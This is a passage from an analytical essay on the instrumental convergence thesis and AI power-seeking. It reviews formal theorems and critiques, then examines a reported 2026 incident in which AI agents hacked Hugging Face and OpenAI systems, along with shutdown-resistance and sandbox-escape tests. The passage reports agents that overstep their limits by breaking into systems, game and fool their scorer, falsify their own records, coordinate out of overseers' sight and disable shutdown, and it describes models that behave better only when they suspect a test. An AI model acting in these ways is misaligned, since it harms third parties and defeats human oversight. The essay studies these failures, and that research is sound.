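Link 4, the step from unintended goals to catastrophic power-seeking, relies on the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's version, certain means, such as survival and resources, make success more likely for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

### From useful to catastrophic

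The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the thesis often run together.

1. Goal realisation: power and similar means would make success more likely for many goals in many situations.
2. Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

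Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict what he will do for money, we have to know what else he cares about. The third claim needs a further argument, about degree. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

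An agent may also decide not to pursue something useful because it would have to give up something it values more. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time more than the wealth. An AI whose only goal was to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would get the milk later if it stopped to hoard resources. Some people have told Gallow that such drawbacks would matter little to a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. That is a fair reply about time and scruples, but a more capable agent is also less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

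### Three endings out of four

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) make the best-known attempt to prove a version of the thesis. They study which actions are best for most possible goals in environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and earns a reward that depends on that state.

Suppose Dana's assistant can either shut down permanently or stay on, pass through a waiting state, and settle permanently into managing calendars, sorting photographs or playing chess. We draw a reward for each state independently from the same distribution, and the assistant maximises its average reward over the long run. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on led to a thousand possible end states, shutting down would be best only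 about once in a thousand draws.

The result depends on patience. Suppose the assistant multiplies a reward that is k steps away by γ^k, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If the rewards come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then

P(staying on is best) = 1/2 + γ/4

When γ is 0, only the next state counts, so the assistant has no special reason to avoid shutdown and is as likely to prefer one action as the other. The probability that it prefers to avoid shutdown approaches three quarters as γ approaches 1.

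Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The waiting state has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

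This definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is the best choice. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a state with more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is the better choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

The general theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of these arrangements and on one of the other states in 18. Staying on is therefore best in three times as many arrangements as shutdown, whatever the four numbers are, and Turner and colleagues compare this to winning a vote among the arrangements. The ratio is three to one because, whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of calendars, photographs or chess gives three different arrangements in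 which staying on is best.

The same reasoning works in larger environments if the options one action leaves open contain a copy of the options another leaves open, meaning that one can relabel the states in the smaller set to fit inside the larger one. At least as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to a single "game over" state, whereas survival keeps thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions over the game's states, the best long-run policy therefore avoids immediate death, although few of those reward functions resemble the real score.

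Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, because most real tasks involve hidden information and trained policies are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Decision rules that are easy to redirect

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A decision rule is *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule has no goals and doesn't compare A with B, yet it chooses B under five of the six settings. A "stubborn" rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, because no setting changes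 its choice.

If one set of outcomes is larger than another, as survival is in Pac-Man, retargetable rules will lead to outcomes in the larger set under most of their settings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this result to agents that choose optimally, at random, or by what they have learned from exploring, and to policies trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

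This answers the complaint that real agents are imperfect, but it also shows that the result depends little on intelligence or goals. The result concerns what happens across all of a rule's settings, so its relevance to AI depends on how a real system gets its settings. A language model assistant is highly retargetable, because a new prompt gives it a new job. But people write the prompts, and they don't choose requests by shuffling the values of all possible outcomes. A system trained only to imitate people is more like the stubborn rule, since it would keep imitating them no matter how someone shuffled a reward function.

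### Goals are not a random draw

Thorstad makes this objection with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values the outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values. If blackmail and murder are added as options, a crime is best in three quarters of the ways of assigning values to the four options, just as staying on was for Dana's assistant, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. He expects that a superintelligence with decent training data and some capacity for moral learning would likewise not have its values by luck.

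Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements are more likely than others, and that designers try to specify good rewards. They add that reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't show how hard it is. In his earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objected that a theorem with no assumptions about designers shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

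The number of states also depends on how someone draws up the model. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can wander among but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, and staying on still leads to three endings, a random draw of rewards favours Dreamland three times in four. If agents would go there, developers could make them safe by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being switched off, then the number of states on each side doesn't predict its choice, either in this model or in the original one with shutdown.

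Dreamland seems to me a decisive objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but the thesis has a better defence that needs no counting.

Developers train AI systems to do things in the world, and hardly any of those things are done in Dreamland. Nearly all the goals that customers pay for go better if the system stays on until it finishes. This supports the claim that survival is useful for many goals, based on what people want from AI rather than on goals drawn at random.

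### Keeping options open and taking over

Thorstad objects that even if agents would avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that they would disempower humanity. In Turner's sense of power, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Removing people could also close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And an agent may value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

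An informal argument meant to fill this gap is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, meaning agents with the wrong goals, and that these agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that nearly any agent will be misaligned to some extent, and that even one that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count. He argues that a catastrophe requires an agent that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or that values something else so much that it outweighs any harm to people. He grants that poor generalisation and training on imperfect proxies can both produce wrong goals, but notes that many of the standard examples, such as the agent that hoarded keys, come from very simple systems.

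Thorstad also argues that language models take account of what instructions leave unsaid. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o and told it that a quick cure was its only aim. Its response listed sensible strategies and rejected giving people tumours, on the grounds that the purpose of a cure was to save lives and prevent suffering.

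This is good evidence against the fear that AI will misread a request the way a malicious genie would. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because a model can describe the right action and then do something else, as one of the ships' dispatchers did. Thorstad (2024) treats understanding and conduct separately, arguing that we can't simply assume either that a superintelligence would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong or that it would understand and not care. MIRI's argument relies on the second possibility, so it also needs the case for link 3.

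The same paper describes a "wise fool problem", in which theorists treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but represent their minds with simple reinforcement learning. This criticism is less convincing against Turner and colleagues, whose theorem concerns which actions are best and leaves open how the agent works them out. They do simplify the agent's goals by attaching rewards only to states, so an agent in their model can't object to lying as such unless the state records that it lied.

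### What random desires favour

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence called Sia has randomly chosen desires. For every way the world could be, he draws a random number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount. Sia can care about anything, including how she brings an outcome about.

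In a one-off choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either. If chance, rather than Dana's assistant, decided whether the assistant would end up with calendars, photographs or chess, staying on would be best only half of the time. Staying on had an advantage in the earlier example only because the assistant could choose later.

With more acts or more stages, Gallow finds three biases. If the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by

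‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. The measure is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds and 0.5 for an even draw from four. An uncertain act averages good and bad worlds, so its value tends to lie near the middle, and it is seldom the best of several. This doesn't obviously favour power, since Sia may be unable to predict what she will do after enhancing her own mind.

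In many simple cases, Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her choose the first. She compares that one outcome with the better of the two she could get by keeping her desires. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general principle in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

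Finally, Sia favours acts that give her more choices later. Gallow shows that this tendency can conflict with self-preservation. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she commits to a plan at the start, she will probably play.

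Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but only weakly supports the claim that catastrophe is the default. He warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. However, he also finds that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being Sia's choice, which means at least 25 per cent when there are three acts. That is alarming if one of the three is a takeover, though the figure depends on how one divides up the acts.

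His results also can't show that real AI would be safe. If training doesn't pick an AI's goals at random, those goals could favour power less than Sia's random desires do, or much more. Resources are probably more useful for long projects in a competitive market than for the average possible goal.

### When power is the default

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes and that we know almost nothing about its utilities. On this assumption, we don't expect the agent to favour any particular outcome, and we rule out no pattern of utilities except indifference to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

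Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. He makes this definition precise in four ways and proves results about how an agent with random goals would choose between a more powerful position and a less powerful one.

| X gives more power than Y because | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | More likely X than Y |
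| X offers every lottery that Y does, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certainly X |
| X offers every lottery that Y does after a relabelling of outcomes, and more | At least as likely X as Y |
| X offers them after a relabelling, with room to improve in every direction | More likely X than Y |

Survival roughly fits the first row, because an agent that stays alive can usually get the outcome its death would have led to by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Money, energy and computing power might fit the second row if they help with every goal, though Tarsney calls this an idealisation.

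Most real choices fit none of the rows, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position X lets an agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. Position Y lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. It chooses X, because its expected utility is 1 from X and 5/6 from Y. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It chooses Y, because its expected utility is 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know.

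Absolute power is an exception. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can get whatever it likes best, so whatever its utility function, no position is better for it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore most informative about an agent with a good chance of near-total control, and much less informative about agents in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can hope for such control and trying for it is dangerous.

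One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. But once people want different things and won't give way, one person's power limits another's. Shutdown is a clear example, since an assistant can secure control of its off switch only if people lose that control.

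### How much an agent would give up for power

A simple sum shows what link 4 depends on. Let success in seizing power be worth 1 to the agent and failure be worth 0. Let p be the probability of success, c the cost that the agent itself puts on the attempt, including any lies or harm, and u what it expects if it carries on without seizing power. It will make the attempt if

p − c > u

Suppose p is 0.9 and c is 0.05, so the attempt is worth 0.85. If Dana's assistant wants only to get her to Thursday's meeting, and booking a coach will work 98% of the time, it will book the coach. If it has a standing goal of keeping her punctual for decades, and expects people to replace it within a year, u might be 0.3, so it would make the attempt. A standing goal makes power more attractive because the agent has more to lose and more time to use what it gains.

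However, a task-bound goal is not enough to make an agent safe. If seizing power were almost certain to succeed and had no downside for the agent, it would be worth more than 0.98 even for the sake of one meeting. Only something else the agent valued could then hold it back. An assistant that cared enough about honesty or human control might put c at 2, and it would then not try to seize power however likely it was to succeed. Link 4 is therefore strong for a very capable agent that has a standing goal and values little else, and weak for an agent with limited goals and firm scruples.

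Defenders can answer Thorstad that his bank example assumes the scruples they expect AI to lack. Link 3 concerns whether AI will lack them, which instrumental convergence can't settle. Defenders can also say that a single agent that succeeds in seizing power is enough for catastrophe, whereas his third claim requires a wide range of agents to do so. If a hundred separately trained systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing to try, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 63 per cent. Other AI systems might stop it, but that is a different objection from saying that agents don't seek power. Tarsney makes the related point that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

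Tarsney also considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to power. If we knew nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power would be as likely as an attraction to it, so the general tendency to seek power might survive. But developers can influence an agent's preferences, and can try to train in an aversion to power. Tarsney doesn't claim that this training will fail, and thinks it's unclear how hard alignment will be.

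### Whether anyone could test the thesis

Bostrom doesn't specify how wide the range of goals is, how many agents will pursue power or how much power they will pursue. An AI that asked for more memory could therefore count as confirming his thesis, while one that accepted shutdown need not count against it, because the thesis allows exceptions. Gallow notes that when people say an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, as they often do, they can mean either that the resources would be useful to have or that it would be rational to pursue them. Only the second claim can be used to predict behaviour, though the first is easier to defend.

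Even the claim that power is useful needs a clearer meaning. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we need to specify what we are comparing against. Extra computing power might raise the chance that Dana arrives on time compared with an assistant that does nothing, but not compared with one that simply books the coach.

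*Against Instrumental Convergence* rejects the thesis at an earlier step, arguing that most possible minds don't maximise utility in the usual sense. This objection holds against a claim about all possible minds, but developers are deliberately building systems that pursue goals.

Defenders think the thesis has predictive content. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could recognise it as the product of advanced technology without knowing its purpose, because many different purposes would lead to similar designs. That inference is sound for a finished machine, but predicting what a particular AI will do next is harder, because that depends on its opportunities, its other values and what it would have to give up.

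A conditional version of the claim is easier to test. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats instrumental goals as what becomes necessary once people give a system an end to pursue over a long period in a particular environment, and notes that empirical evidence about such goals is limited. Researchers could give an agent a long task, block its progress, and record whether it takes access or resources that nobody granted it. They could then vary the length of the task, the drawbacks of the forbidden route and the agent's instructions. Such experiments would test the second of Thorstad's claims for one kind of agent at a time. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 also provide evidence, though it is less controlled.

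## What AI agents have done when blocked from finishing a task

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents long exercises in computer hacking, many of which turned out to be impossible to solve as instructed. About 700 of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest independent account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days and gave them the messages the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

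### An exercise with no solution

The exercises came from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises, the flaw offers no way to reach the code. This was unintended, and it happened because finding a flaw is much easier than proving that someone could use it.

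About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying even when a task seemed impossible.

ExploitGym measures how well a model can attack computers, so OpenAI had disabled the classifiers that normally block such work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reported that the company had also made the models less likely to refuse it. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and separate from other agents. But all the agents fetched software from the same internal store, and they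 found ways to misuse that store.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

According to Patel, the trouble began in May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. Some of the training tasks were impossible, for instance because they needed internet access that OpenAI had forgotten to provide. By 12 May, some agents had learned to leave each other messages in the software store, and two weeks later they used the store to reach the internet. Both tricks raised the agents' scores, so training reinforced them. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI fixed a flaw the agents had used, which also wiped their messages, but its incident team didn't realise that the agents had built a communication network.

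OpenAI launched the ExploitGym runs on 7 July. The next evening, an agent with an impossible exercise left a message in the store asking for help. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret code for any exercise. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the code. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the program would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the right flaw. They spent the following days trying to fool that check.

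On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own programs on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A large share stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July.

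In a forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### What the agents were looking for

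When OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, SiliconANGLE reported that the models had sought the answer instead of solving the challenge as intended, and The Decoder also reported that they aimed to steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack, and most expressed several.

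| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of these agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly because of solutions or records. The early reports therefore identified a common aim but missed the more important one. Many agents were confident that their exercise had no solution, so they had little reason to try to steal one.

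The counts are rough. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. For most of their analysis they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### Evidence of planning

The agents' unnecessary effort to fool the scorer is among the best evidence that they were planning. They predicted that the scorer would reject the code they had found, so they held off submitting it and looked for actions that would change that result. An agent that had merely learned to submit whatever code it found would have submitted it and passed.

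One agent's reasoning reads almost like the planner's formula, with a probability and a value for each outcome. Just before submitting its code, the agent considered running an experiment on the scoring process. It put the chance that the code was already right at over 90 per cent and the chance that the experiment would spoil its result at over 10 per cent, then cancelled the experiment.

These agents thought of breaking into a server when they ran short of information, much as Gillen had expected a research AI to do if it ran short of computing power. However, they had been given a hacking exercise, which made the idea an obvious one, and months of training had rewarded similar tricks. An agent blocked during a biology project might not think of it as readily.

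Some critics object to describing the agents in human terms. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the AI industry for reading intentions into whatever models do. One of its examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who described the attack as part of a general strategy to understand how the models would be graded. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues.

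This is a fair warning about words such as "desperate" and "conspiracy", which Patel uses freely. But consequentialist planning requires only that an agent choose between actions based on forecasts of their results, and the agents' days of work on an imaginary check are hard to explain without such a forecast. A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what happens inside it, but these agents' actions matched their written reasoning over several days.

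### Scruples that rarely changed anything

The agents understood their instructions. One noted that the user had authorised attacks only on the target server, and Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Another carried on after reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and took no part in it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for their consent. An agent that had found the way into Hugging Face refused because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the third agent obeyed.

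An agent that cared only about its score would have had no reason to refuse that email. So these agents were not quite the ruthless planners that Byrnes expects, but their scruples did little to restrain them when a task was unfinished. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none that tried.

At least a fifth of the agents also showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent managed to falsify some record of their actions, though only in small tests. They explained this as a way to trick the automated scorer and very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people. Some, however, gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions when uploading them to Hugging Face.

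Agents in other cases manipulated people more freely. Moody describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents created fake human identities and used them for social engineering. In an incident revealed in September 2026, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board, and impersonated one of its administrators.

### Whether the theory predicted it

The commentator thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the episode "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He wrote that readers would have dismissed it as too on the nose if it had been published as a story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) emphasise that the agents acquired resources and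 internet access and systematically investigated "their own mortality".

Wijk and colleagues do not report that the agents feared death, although the phrase about mortality suggests it. The agents' working environments occasionally reset to an earlier state, and many agents tried to predict or cause these resets. The aim was for a reset to replace the program they had to attack with an easier version, or to erase the parts of their transcripts that showed cheating. Some preserved their work by backing up their notes in case of a reset.

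The philosopher Maarten Boudry, by contrast, thinks the agents in the Hugging Face incident had no goals beyond the assigned task, whereas evolution gave animals goals that hold across contexts and a resistance to interference. He sees no evidence that the agents resisted shutdown or reprogramming, and says that when Hugging Face's security team intervened, "that was the end of it". In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, he had already disputed the idea that AI would develop a drive to preserve itself.

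The transcripts partly support him. After the lockout, one agent found that its access had expired, considered getting a new credential and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its login details no longer worked. Neither tried to get around the lockout. But most of the agents had no chance to resist, because their runs ended suddenly and apparently without warning. Their failure to resist is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done with an hour's notice.

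After the lockout, agents resumed attacking OpenAI's software store, and by 13 July they had gained administrator access to it. Over the next six days, they compromised more of OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test run, another model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator login.

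OpenAI says all of this came from attempts to complete the evaluations. If so, Boudry is right about the goals, but this is only partly reassuring. An agent whose goal is limited to its task can gain access that remains after the task ends, and the next agent can use that access. A series of agents could accumulate more and more power this way, even if none of them pursues a goal for longer than a few days.

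In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) doubts that the incident confirms the convergence thesis. Arepo argues that people have defined the thesis so vaguely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world. Arepo thinks that even on the most favourable interpretation, it is much worse than a good high-level model of AI behaviour should be. Arepo also criticises recent uses of the thesis, including its application to the Hugging Face attack, and recommends replacing it with a more evidence-based framework.

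The details support some of this criticism. The agents did pursue resources, as the thesis would suggest, and two thirds of those in the sample sought shared infrastructure or login details. But contrary to what the thesis would suggest about survival, many volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs. The thesis can explain this if survival is only a means, which an agent will give up when that serves its goal better, but then it would have fit the opposite result too. The model's training in persistence, the impossible exercises and the shared software store would have been more useful than the thesis for predicting the attack.

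### Working for other agents

Some agents' behavior also doesn't fit easily with Boudry's view that the agents cared only about their assigned tasks. Several lines of research on the message board depended on agents volunteering to fail their own exercise so that others could learn something. One volunteer still had most of its budget left when others urged it to end its run early for an experiment. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

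Many of these agents had little to lose by helping. They believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because the code they had calculated already appeared in their transcripts. Several others set up automatic messages to tell the board about the scorer after their own runs had ended, even though a malfunction could have lost them their own result. One said it would never see the message, but that sending it would be "altruistic".

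These agents acted to affect what would happen after their own episode, and to benefit agents with different exercises. Both features bring their behaviour closer to a standing goal than anything else in the incident. Agents also seem to have behaved this way more than once. A transcript from 26 June, before the ExploitGym runs, describes agents with different tasks trying to help each other using an earlier message board.

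A trained habit is a simpler explanation. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and an OpenAI researcher suggested this could explain why agents accepted assignments from each other. A model can help any agent it meets without having the goal of making AI agents in general prosper, just as a person can be polite without planning to make the world more polite. To distinguish the habit from such a goal, researchers would have to test whether the model looks for other agents to help when it has no task of its own, or protects them when instructed not to.

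### Tests of shutdown resistance

Most of the ExploitGym agents never received a warning, but experiments can include one. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of simple mathematics problems and access to a computer. Partway through, the model learned that the computer would shut down before it finished. Over more than 100,000 trials, some models disabled the shutdown program and kept working, at rates that differed greatly between models. Some interfered up to 97 per cent of the time even when explicitly told not to.

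Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the prompt's instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. On this interpretation, the models resisted because they misjudged which instruction mattered more, not because they wanted to survive. Ambiguity seems to explain the highest rates of resistance less completely, since those models had been explicitly told to leave the shutdown program alone.

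Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it came in the system prompt, where developers put their general instructions, than when it came from the user. If a fixed preference for survival caused the resistance, it is not obvious why the instruction's placement would matter. Models resisted more when told that they would never run again. This might reflect some concern for survival, or the many stories in which an AI is told this and fights back.

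In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short passage to the end of prompts about situations such as avoiding shutdown or making copies of oneself, and measured how often Qwen3 models chose the power-seeking course. The 30-billion-parameter instruction-following model chose it 82 per cent of the time when the passage encouraged such behaviour and 3 per cent of the time when the passage discouraged it. With the discouraging passage, the larger models chose it slightly less often than the smaller ones.

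Because a sentence or two can change this tendency so much, it looks like part of the task rather than a standing goal. That helps developers who write the prompts themselves. But a short encouraging passage may set off the behaviour just as easily, and it need not come from the developer. At Hugging Face, much of the text that the agents acted on came from other agents, which pressed them to join the attack and keep their promises.

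### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic has tested whether its models will leave a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos 5. If the newer model behaves this well outside the laboratory, developers can train away most of this misconduct within a few versions, which is consistent with the reply from training data.

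But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Suppose a model misbehaves in 39 per cent of the scenarios it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 92 per cent of the scenarios, its measured rate will be

0.08 × 39% ≈ 3.1%

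The model would then have improved only at recognising tests. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the truth may well be a mixture, but the two percentages alone can't rule it out. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model didn't necessarily believe this, but few of those cases can have seemed to it like ordinary work.

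Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. A model that takes a scenario for a puzzle may disable a shutdown program because that looks like the clever solution, even though it would never do so on a company's computers. This could partly explain the Palisade result.

The Hugging Face agents knew they were in an evaluation but still behaved badly. They thought it was a test of hacking skill, so they studied how to pass it. The incident is stronger evidence than a staged scenario that agents will plan their way around an obstacle even when this harms other people, because the victim was a real company and nobody had designed the situation to see how the agents would behave.

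It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the agents shared one message board and influenced each other, so the 700 attackers can't be counted as 700 independent trials. It also can't establish whether the research model had a standing goal, because every run Wijk and colleagues examined gave the agent the same kind of task. The next step would be to give the model other tasks, including some it could finish, and to warn it before switching it off. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and barred even its own researchers from using it.

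## When pursuing an imperfect objective ends in catastrophe

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a high score, and the harm to the company stopped when its staff locked them out. A far more capable system with an equally flawed objective might do harm that nobody could stop. Economists call the underlying problem *Goodhart's law*: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulated an extreme version, in which virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough, but they take no position on whether it is true.

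One reconstruction of the usual argument for the extreme version starts with the claim that what people value is hard to write down, since "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to express in terms of physics. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources, and people cannot survive unlimited disruption. The argument adds that restrictions would fail, because a powerful enough agent could work through people, copy itself, physically break the restrictions or do something its designers never foresaw.

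Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turned part of this argument into a theorem.

### True rewards and proxy rewards

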